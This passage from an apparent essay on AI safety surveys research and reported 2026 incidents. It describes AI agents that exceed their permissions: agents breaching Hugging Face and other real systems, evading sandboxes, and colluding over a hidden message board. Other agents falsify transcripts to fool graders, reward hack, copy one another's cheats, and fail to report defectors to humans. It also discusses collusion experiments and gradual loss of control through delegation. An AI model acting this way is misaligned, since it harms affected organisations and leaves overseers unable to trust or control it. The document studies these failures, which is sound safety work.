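Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and same-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The particular mix seems to matter more. Gemini and Claude colluded more with each other than either did with its own copies, while firms in markets with one model from each developer earned roughly competitive profits. Even that last result is uncertain, because none of the differences for the seven mixed markets is statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

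The GPT model kept most markets from settling, though it wasn't competing. In 14 of the 20 all-GPT runs, prices drifted far above the monopoly level, where every firm lost customers. In Hammond's terms, this is miscoordination. People couldn't count on a model like this to resist a defector, though it might also be bad at helping one.

The colluding models also rarely punished rivals for undercutting them. After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude responded to a rival's new price cut by cutting their own price only about one time in five. The firms that slightly undercut Gemini earned more than it did. If AI systems punished defectors as rarely outside a pricing game, deterrence between them would be weak, but the game doesn't test that directly.

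In *Institutional AI* (2026), models from OpenAI, xAI and Google competed in pairs by choosing how much to produce, with 90 runs under each set of rules. According to Lee's summary, models from different developers colluded about as much as two copies of the same model. Banning collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

Differences in the agents' goals or information seem to be more effective at reducing collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two copies of DeepSeek-R1 with instructions to pursue long-term profit raised prices to 22% above the competitive level. When one of them pursued only immediate profit, the increase was 10%, and when one had less market data, it was 7%. Pairing a model with another less than half its size made almost no difference, as prices still rose by 21%. But against Q-learning,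 an older type of algorithm that doesn't use language, the increase was only 2% to 8%.

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of copies. Three copies raised prices by 36%, four by 11% and five by 3%. However, four copies of Claude or Gemini colluded strongly in Lee's market, so adding sellers doesn't reliably prevent collusion.

These results support Drexler's view that different roles and knowledge make collusion harder. They give less support to the hope that using AI systems from several companies will keep people safe. Models from two companies may cooperate about as well as copies of one model if they receive the same information and have the same things to gain.

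Lee cites some related evidence from real markets, in research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. One competitor that made its decisions differently seems to have been enough to keep prices down.

### Copies that make the same choice

Lee's experiment also provides an unusually clear example of correlated systems. In the first period, a firm has no history to learn from and can't see the other firms' choices. Each model faced this situation 220 times. Gemini chose a price of exactly 3.00 every time and Claude exactly 2.50, even though the settings allowed random variation. DeepSeek's and GPT's opening prices varied widely. So copies of a model may be perfectly correlated on some questions and not on others, and developers would have to test this for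 each model.

Two players who can't communicate may still coordinate if one option stands out to both. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main railway station. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points, and *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) applies his idea to AI models. A price of 3.00 seems to be a focal point for Gemini, and 2.50 for Claude. Copies of the same model therefore agreed immediately, while Gemini and Claude had to find a common price by watching each other, which they did in all 20 runs. Having different focal points would therefore protect people only if the systems had to act before they could observe one another.

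Copies can also make the same mistake. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices stayed at 3.00, and each firm earned less than half its competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as stable and cooperative. Similarly, a thousand copies of a misaligned model might all attempt a takeover at a bad moment, or all overlook a good one. Correlation makes copies more likely to act together without making them more likely to succeed.

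One reason models behave alike is that most large models are trained on many of the same websites and books. Another is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a strong preference for cats, and had it write sequences of numbers. When they trained a "student" model on the numbers, which contained nothing about cats, it sometimes developed the same preference.

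Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning when teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when their base models differed. A company that trains its next model on the output of an earlier one might therefore pass on a hidden preference without noticing. A rival's model with a different base would be much less likely to pick up the preference from the same output. Subliminal learning would therefore mainly make models within a family more alike.

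The effect may also depend on how developers train the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If this is right, subliminal learning is a less general source of correlation than it first seemed. Models could still become alike by learning from the overt content of one another's text.

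### Cheating that spreads

AI systems that start out different can also influence one another while they work. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave agents programming tasks that they could not complete honestly. One task was to write a function that identifies leap years, but one of its five tests wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year. An agent could pass every test only by cheating, for example by writing code that gave the wrong answer for 1900 alone.

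The researchers set up 420 teams, each with three agents running one of seven models and a fourth agent whose messages the researchers had written. In a third of the teams, the fourth agent announced that it had cheated and that everyone did. In another third, it said it had left the faulty test failing and explained why in its report. In the remaining third, the control group, it said nothing.

Of the 420 agents in each condition, 62.9% cheated with a silent teammate, 66.2% with a cheating teammate and 55.7% with an honest one. The effect on some models was larger than these averages suggest, because the averages include models that had already settled on cheating or on honesty, and a teammate made no difference to those. Among the agents that cheated, 13.7% called cheating normal after hearing from a cheating teammate, compared with 3.4% with a silent one, so some adopted the teammate's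 excuse as well as its behaviour.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the same problem in 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents only needed to see another agent's cheat for it to spread. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled "accepted", but most also copied one labeled "rejected". When an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

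Cheating on a programming test is very different from trying to gain power, and an agent risks little by doing it. Still, these results support the assumption in Granovetter's model that one participant's behaviour changes what others do. They also complicate Barak's hope that people will learn from early failures, since other AI systems may learn from them too. If people catch one agent cheating, they may need to shut it down and also prevent other agents from learning its method. Encouragingly, the honest teammate in Ozer and colleagues' experiment had about twice as much effect on behaviour as the cheating one.

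### Refusing to join without telling anyone

When an AI system refuses to help a defector, the defector has one fewer accomplice, but people may still not find out about the attempt. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Avalon-M1*, using a model they had trained to work as an organization. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight other copies, which divide the work and communicate on a message board. During training, every copy receives the same reward, based on what the group achieves.

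At several stages of training, Zarov and colleagues tested the model in three scenarios, which involved a takeover, a cyberattack and whistleblowing. No agent took control from humans or joined the cyberattack, and at every stage at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. But as training continued, the agents became less likely to tell humans about the takeover or the cyberattack. In the whistleblowing scenario, reporting fell partway through training and then recovered.

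Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because nothing in the training rewarded it. Their experiments compare earlier and later versions of one model, so they don't isolate this cause. If the suspicion is correct, developers may be able to reverse the decline by rewarding reports to humans, which Zarov and colleagues plan to try. The decline would be harder to reverse if agents kept quiet out of loyalty to their group.

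An example with invented numbers shows why a decline in reporting matters. Suppose ten AI systems notice a defector, and each has a 20% chance of telling people. If they decide independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. If each system's chance falls to 5%, the overall chance falls to 40%. If all ten are copies that make the same choice, they provide only one chance of a report, so the overall chance is 20% in the first case and 5% in the second.

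The mildest way for one AI system to protect another is to not report its misbehavior. It could also give the misbehaving system a good review, or copy its weights to another server before a shutdown. We can't tell from a drop in reporting whether a system would go that far. To find out, researchers would need to compare how a model treats a copy of itself, a rival company's model and an ordinary program when people want to delete them. A model that saves all three may just be reluctant to destroy things. If it saves only its copies, people would have more reason to rely on rival companies' models to report it.

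### How much the prompts explain

Some of these results may reflect the researchers' instructions more than any lasting tendency of the models. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) uses a prompt that gives agents a way to report others and makes every agent responsible for reporting violations, so agents that file reports are partly following instructions. Such an experiment can help people design mutual supervision, but it can't show whether agents would report anyone without being asked.

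Prompts can have a very large effect. Fish and colleagues also ran two-bidder auctions, 12 with each of two prompts. When told that lower winning bids mean higher profits, each bidder made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value. When told that higher bids win more often, each made 0.6%, and collusion almost disappeared. Ozer and colleagues pressured their agents by telling them that three earlier attempts had failed and that the team leader had criticized them. In their earlier work, this was the only kind of pressure that increased cheating.

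Models may also recognize that they are in an experiment. Keppo and colleagues note that training data include textbooks on competition between a few sellers, so a model may treat a pricing game as a familiar exercise. In a scenario about a takeover or a cyberattack, a model might guess that its developers are testing it and behave as they would like. It could then refuse or report more often in the experiment than in real work. Role-play could have the opposite effect if a model misbehaves because it thinks the story calls for it.

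This problem is less likely to distort comparisons between randomly chosen groups than the rates themselves. Ozer and colleagues put all their agents under the same pressure on the same kind of impossible task, so general suspicion of a test should have been about as common with a silent teammate as with a cheating one. But the cheating teammate's message could have given some agents an extra hint about what the researchers were studying.

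## Incidents in 2026: what AI agents did when they acted outside their limits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Nobody had planned this as an experiment, so it avoids one weakness of the laboratory studies, in which a model may produce the behavior that researchers seem to be looking for. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to take over, but hundreds of them worked together for days in ways that OpenAI had tried to prevent. The attack and several smaller incidents from the same months offer some evidence of how agents treat limits, people and one another.

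### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To pass a task, an agent must attack a target program through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. OpenAI left out some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

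Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages. Perhaps 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's tasks cannot be completed using the flaw named in the instructions. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks found that it could leave messages in the agents' shared store of software packages and asked for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Around 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

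The agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how flags were obtained. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and believed that a grader would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool the grader they imagined, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how that grader worked.

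Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 as seeking infrastructure or login details that the group could share, and 21 as aiming to help other agents. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, agents may gain access to other people's computers with no goal beyond a test score.

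The impossible tasks also gave the agents little to lose. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. An agent that expects to fail anyway has a low attempt threshold. But the agents had no prospect of lasting control, since their runs would end when their computing budgets ran out. Some gave up their own chance of passing to try out an idea for the others. Their behavior therefore doesn't show what they would do if they could expect to keep what they took.

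### Joining, refusing and reporting

On 11 July an agent confirmed that one way into Hugging Face's systems worked. Within hours, the share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. This resembles the riots in Granovetter's model, in which each person joins once enough others have. One agent reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But the agents may also have responded independently to the news that the method worked, since nearly all of them ran on one model and had the same goal. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need some agents that knew the method worked but didn't know others were using it.

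Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. The agent that had proposed the plan then dropped it. OpenAI quotes agents that declined to join after seeing the message board, and says that some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Others were easy to persuade. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, but when another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorization and went ahead.

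None of the agents told a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it, though they didn't look for one. A few posted warnings on the message board instead. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting people, the chance that none would do so would have been about one in 170,000. So either each agent's chance was far below 1%, or the agents were so alike that having many of them gave people almost no extra protection.

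The agents may have stayed silent for reasons other than loyalty. Giving them a clear way to report might help, and so might rewarding them for reporting, which Zarov and colleagues plan to try. OpenAI thinks its agents' unauthorized communication began as an extension of training in which some of them could delegate work to others.

The agents sometimes overwrote one another's files, ignored requests to pause and impersonated each other by accident. After one such mix-up, at least 19 agents began using digital signatures, which let others check who wrote a message. They signed 429 messages in all. A signature doesn't prove that its author will keep a promise, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it. Still, within five days the agents had set up part of what they would need to trust one another.

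OpenAI accidentally gave the agents an opportunity to coordinate when it let them all use the same tool. But the attack is weak evidence about a world with several competing developers, because all the agents came from one company and most were working on the same kind of problem.

The evidence is also open to some doubt. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes but not lying, and they weren't confident that they would have noticed deception. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests of ways to fool the grader, but better forgeries would have been harder to spot.

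### How long people took to notice

The agents began communicating about two months before the attack. OpenAI found that on 12 May an agent in a training run had left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the board, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. The leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't understand what the board was or why it mattered until after the attack.

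Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. At that point Hugging Face did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers and ten weeks after the first note.

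By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, reached some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. People could reverse most of this. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials, and OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and started rebuilding the cluster. But replacing credentials doesn't undo the copying of private data. On 23 July OpenAI believed it had stopped all work with the family of models behind the attack, but it later found one more version and shut that down on 29 July.

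OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six affected, or about one in 23,500. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) places the incidents between April and July, so the earliest went unnoticed for about three months. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of the three organizations hadn't noticed either.

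These agents were supposed to attack fictional targets, but a setup error had left them connected to the internet. Paganini (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that the three models involved each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. Even models from one developer may therefore respond differently to the same kind of mistake.

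AISI found its own case much faster. It had deliberately given agents access to the internet for a hacking test, and on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its machines. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, all since 25 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

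Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left for them. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, found no resulting harm, and worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what was left behind. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made them think there was no permitted solution, but agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

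### Whether the failures grew

Barak's prediction that failures would visibly grow fits the events at OpenAI quite well. On 8 May one agent tried to reach the internet and failed. By 26 May agents had succeeded, by 26 June they had administrator rights over the shared software store, and on 11 July they were inside another company's systems. The earlier failures resembled the later ones in that they involved the same tool, the same kind of message board and often an impossible task. Kokotajlo had asked Barak for examples of small failures that closely resemble a large one, and the events at OpenAI are a reasonable example, though people could recover from the large failure too.

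These early failures were less useful as warnings than Barak might have hoped. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that unauthorized communication and attempts to get around technical limits had become more common as training went on. The trend was in the data during training, but OpenAI noticed it only afterwards. It estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That might be enough time to stop a similar attack if somebody acts on the alert, but staff had already decided against stopping a run in June.

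It is harder to say whether failures are growing across the industry. The number of known incidents rose sharply in late July and August, partly because companies had started looking for them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organization disclosed cases on the same day as AISI. Lowenstein Sandler says two disclosures by AI companies in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. The incidents also happened under different conditions. About 8% of AISI's runs went wrong, compared with 0.004% of the runs Anthropic reviewed, but AISI gave its agents free access to the internet and a hard task.

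The incidents grew in scale, but the known damage stayed limited and people took back control in every case. Claude models had already entered real companies' systems, but not on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI calls the first known unauthorized attack by a group of AI agents. Ten weeks of events at one company are too few to show whether failures are growing exponentially.

This record includes only failures that somebody detected. Anthropic's cases might still be unknown if OpenAI's agents hadn't attacked Hugging Face. The July agents were fairly easy to study once people looked, because they described their plans openly in their reasoning and rarely tried to hide from humans. Agents like those in Greenblatt's example, which can hide until they are able to win, would leave no such record, so nobody can tell from these incidents whether such agents exist. One of the investigators,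 writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

### Whether the repairs reached the cause

Pessimists expected developers to respond to failures with patches that leave the cause in place, and OpenAI's first repair is a clear example. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the route that agents had used to gain administrator rights, withdrew their credentials and rebuilt the shared software store, which also erased the message board. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new board. Many of them still had impossible tasks, and OpenAI had not changed how it trained the models.

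OpenAI responded much more broadly after the attack. It stopped using the research model and its derivatives, and it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for its results) on the latest models it planned to release. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It now requires automatic monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools during reinforcement learning or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

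The pauses gave OpenAI time to make these changes and kept it from rewarding the same behaviour in new models in the meantime, but they couldn't change what existing models had already learned. Removing the research model didn't fully solve the problem either, because on 19 July agents running on another internal model used material the earlier agents had left to regain administrator access to the software store.

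Other changes target the causes OpenAI identified, which include cheating for rewards, persisting with impossible tasks and adopting goals from other agents. OpenAI is training models to say when a task is broken, to stop safely and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. However, such training may lower the observed rate of misbehaviour without lowering the actual rate, as Barak's co-author warned about scheming. An early result from OpenAI shows that models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. This benefits ordinary users, but it also means that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting and may return when a company tests the same model without those protections.

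Anthropic also paused some of its work. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company moved 150 product engineers mainly to security, introduced new rules for outside testers and then resumed testing. It also planned an independent review with METR. The review would be more informative if it covered how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside the scope of the investigation at OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. Without an outside assessment, people have to rely on the developer's own judgement of its fixes.

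OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which showed that a leading developer will sometimes give up a product for safety reasons, even with rivals close behind. But keeping the model from customers would not alone have prevented an attack like the one in July, which came mainly from a model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

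## Power that AI systems gain by being given it

People chose to give AI systems most of the access they have, since a system can't pay invoices without access to a bank account or fix a program without permission to change it. This is sanctioned delegation, in which people or institutions knowingly hand tasks, decisions or resources to AI systems. By contrast, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face by taking access that nobody had meant to give them. If sanctioned delegation goes far enough, people could lose control of their future without any AI system defecting. They could also leave AI systems in a position where defecting would succeed.

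### What institutions need people for

Economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these institutions have never been able to work without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

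In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and workers' pay has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply your coffee because they want wages, and you can pay for it because somebody wants your work. If AI systems did almost all work more cheaply than people, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what those people need.

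Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers. A government that taxes skilled workers has a reason to run good schools, and one whose soldiers might refuse to fire on protesters has a reason not to provoke protests. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and so have less need to listen to their citizens. A state that had automated police and lived on taxes from AI companies might be similar. It could still hold elections, but they would matter less if politicians relied on AI systems to work out which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

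Oil is an imperfect comparison. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which shows that a government can keep serving its citizens when it needs their taxes less. But Norway still needs Norwegians as nurses, officials and soldiers, and no state has yet been able to do without people in all these roles at once.

Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote most of the world's stories and arguments and passed them on to one another.

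People might try to use one institution to correct another, for example by having the state share out the wealth that AI produces. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this can move the problem from one institution to the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxing people's work and spending, so a long general strike would ruin it. After automation, it gets 90% from AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The citizens may be richer, but a strike would cost the government very little, and the government could ruin them by stopping the payments.

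Competition would make it hard for anyone to avoid giving power to AI systems. A company whose managers check every decision its AI makes may lose customers to one whose managers don't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its army may fear one that doesn't. Expectations can have the same effect. If students think AI will replace translators within ten years, few will train as translators, and employers will then need the AI.

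### Slow decline and sudden breakdown

The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a similar scenario. It is easier to train an AI system to achieve something people can measure than something they want. For instance, a police force could use AI to reduce reported crimes, but the system might do this by discouraging people from reporting them. For a while people would notice and choose better measures. Later the systems would become too complicated for people to correct, so people would leave this to other AI systems, which would again pursue something measurable. Christiano thinks there may never be a point at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

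In the second part, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. They do well in training because that helps them gain influence, and people give them more to do because they are useful and seem harmless. Failures happen occasionally, such as an automated company taking its customers' money and disappearing. Christiano warns that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. Eventually the world depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. From then on, systems that seek influence have more to gain from the aftermath of such a failure than from continuing to behave well.

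That is a decisive defection opportunity, and people create it by delegating. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. Any response they attempt might depend on the same forces.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes a future without any such betrayal in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Highly automated companies in mining, construction and other industries prefer to trade with one another because they can make deals faster, and in time they form a "production web" that no longer needs anything from people. By the time people are sure that these companies don't serve them, the companies' facilities are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to stop them. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that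 people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Christiano objected that each company's AI would have to be misaligned for this to happen. An AI that served its shareholders would warn them, and would work as hard to secure food for them as it did to build factories. Critch replied that a board might tell its automated chief executive to stop checking in, even after a warning, because the meetings slowed the company down. Each board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but none would want to go first. Critch's reply partly answers the objection, since it explains why a company might take risks its owners dislike. It explains less convincingly why the owners would still fail to agree once they were running out of water.

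*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how harms from AI could accumulate until society collapses. In its example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids. Society might survive any one of these problems, but together they leave it so fragile that a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to the next.

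This collapse would happen at a particular time, but preventing the final shock might only delay it until the next shock. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. The collapse also wouldn't be a takeover, because AI systems need not control anything afterwards. It is more like Carlsmith's long-term correlation advantage, where many separate failures add up, except that nobody has to seek power.

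### What the adoption figures measure

To judge how far delegation has gone, we need to separate use, reliance and authority. A hospital uses an AI system if doctors ask it to draft letters. The hospital relies on the system if it has laid off its typists and would struggle to write the letters without the system. The system has authority if it can discharge a patient without a doctor's approval. A hospital can have any one of these without much of the others. For example, a fire alarm that unlocks the doors has authority over them, but the hospital relies on it very little because staff could easily unlock them by hand.

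About 22% of American firms used AI in July 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to Census Bureau survey results in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). This is the broadest figure, but it measures only use, so a firm with one employee who uses a chatbot can count the same as a firm that runs its warehouses with AI. If the share of firms using AI kept growing by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in early 2031.

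McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Agents act on their own more than chatbots do, so this figure comes closer to measuring how much authority firms give AI. But a firm may be scaling agents in only one department, and the figure doesn't show what the agents may do without approval. The share of firms reporting any effect from AI on operating profit stayed at 37%, which suggests that most firms could still withdraw their AI systems without losing much money.

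The fastest change is inside an AI company. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Of the three figures, this is the closest to a measure of authority, though people still supervise the work. Anthropic produced the figure itself and used its own models to do the ratings. A research group that lets Claude lead a project could probably take it back, but perhaps not at the same speed.

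None of these figures measures reliance directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that would be more informative about authority, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make and how much money they spend without supervision. To measure reliance, someone would have to switch a system off, or at least work out what would happen if they did.

### A week, a month or a year

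One way to do this is to ask how disruptive it would be to withdraw a system within a week, a month or a year. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country's banks let an AI system decide which payments to block as fraudulent. If they switched it off, an older program could still flag 200,000 suspicious payments a day, but a person would have to spend five minutes checking each one. That would take about 2,100 full-time reviewers, and the banks have kept only 200.

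Within a week, the banks could therefore check about a tenth of the suspicious payments. If a tenth of these payments are fraudulent, at an average of $2,000 each, letting the rest through would cost about $36 million a day. Within a month, the banks might borrow 800 people from other departments and check almost half. Within a year, they could hire and train everyone they need. So the banks could recover from delegating this task, but only slowly.

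Now suppose the AI system has also rewritten the payment software over eight years, nobody else understands it, and the engineers who knew the old version have retired. Even a year might not be enough, though the AI system is no more capable than in the first example. The banks could have avoided this by keeping some engineers in practice, but they would have had to pay every year for skills they hardly used.

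The banks might also be able to replace the system with a rival's in a few days. This would help unless the rival's model had the same fault. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* notes that when similar agents fail in the same way, their agreement can look like confirmation that they are right.

If people can't withdraw a system within a week, they may be unable to stop it during a sudden attack, and if they can't withdraw it within a year, they may be unable to reverse a slow loss of control even after they have recognized it. Whether they can meet either deadline also depends on how many systems they have to withdraw at once. One bank could withdraw its system with help from other banks, but that help wouldn't be available if all the banks had to withdraw theirs together.

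Reliance also makes people slower to act on a suspicion. Suppose a government thinks that a defecting payment system would do $100 billion of damage. If switching the system off costs $1 billion, it is worth doing once the chance of defection is above 1%. If the cost rises to $30 billion, that threshold rises to 30%. In practice people may hesitate even when they would lose little by stopping, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2026 when they advised against stopping a test run.

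Delegation therefore moves power to AI systems and makes people less willing to take it back. If people delegated everything, there might be no decisive moment, because AI systems would have no need to seize what they had already been given. Augustus built much of his legal position from powers that others granted him. But people may well delegate most of the work and keep the right to switch the systems off. A misaligned system would then have a reason to attack that remaining control, and more means of doing so each year. It would also have a reason to wait while people kept giving it more power.

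### Will people notice and respond?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect delegation to be slow and people to stay in control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they explain that after a method is invented, people have to build products with it and then change how organizations work, which takes longest. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because their owners first had to rearrange whole buildings around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. They also think people can keep control without approving every action, by auditing systems, limiting their access or installing automatic cut-outs, and that more and more human jobs may consist of such work.

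The Census figures fit this view fairly well. The growth in agents at large firms fits it less well, and Claude's share of research at Anthropic hardly fits it at all. AI companies have staff who understand the systems, and much of their work is already done on computers, so they can adopt AI without rearranging many buildings. A jump in capability would also probably begin at these companies. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories would limit what AI systems could do in the physical world, but it wouldn't stop an AI company from depending on AI to check its own models.

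In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson doubts that AI systems could disempower everyone without being misaligned. People might stop earning wages but would still own the companies and data centres, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. The leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies could learn from truthful assistants that they were about to lose control, and use the assistants to help them reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as a few people gaining extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

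Owning property may protect people less than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landowners started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But those entrepreneurs were also people, and they owned factories. For all people to lose power in this way, AI systems would have to own property themselves or manage it against the owners' interests. Davidson sees no reason why competition would lead people to let AI systems own property.

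The argument about truthful assistants depends on people wanting the truth, and Davidson himself describes a world in which they don't. Hundreds of companies sell AI products, and customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who insist on honest assistants tend to deploy less AI, so they gradually lose influence to those who deploy more. Davidson finds this story more convincing than he expected, but it requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for years, which he thinks may be unlikely. He reasons that people would put millions of AI systems to work on alignment, and that those systems would probably either help solve the problem or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work.

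Davidson also thinks people can leave much of this problem until later, because a gradual danger gives them time to understand it and respond. This is reasonable as long as they can still withdraw the systems once they understand the danger. In the payment example, the banks could have kept their engineers cheaply in the first year, but by the eighth they couldn't replace them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual accounts for leaving out conflict. Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh describe feedback that makes matters worse, but hardly any that counteracts it, such as strikes, new political parties or bans. Jedlička thinks people will react to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done, much as customers who expect a healthy bank to fail can ruin it by rushing to withdraw their money. The transition could therefore take different courses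 or reverse.

I think this is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth transition, but it is less clearly reassuring. People who saw that they were losing power might fight while they could still win, as in Fearon's model of shifting power. A violent struggle over whether to switch off AI systems would be the kind of crisis in which Christiano expects many systems to fail together. So resistance could prevent a gradual loss of control, but it could also cause a sudden one.

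### When delegated power serves a few people

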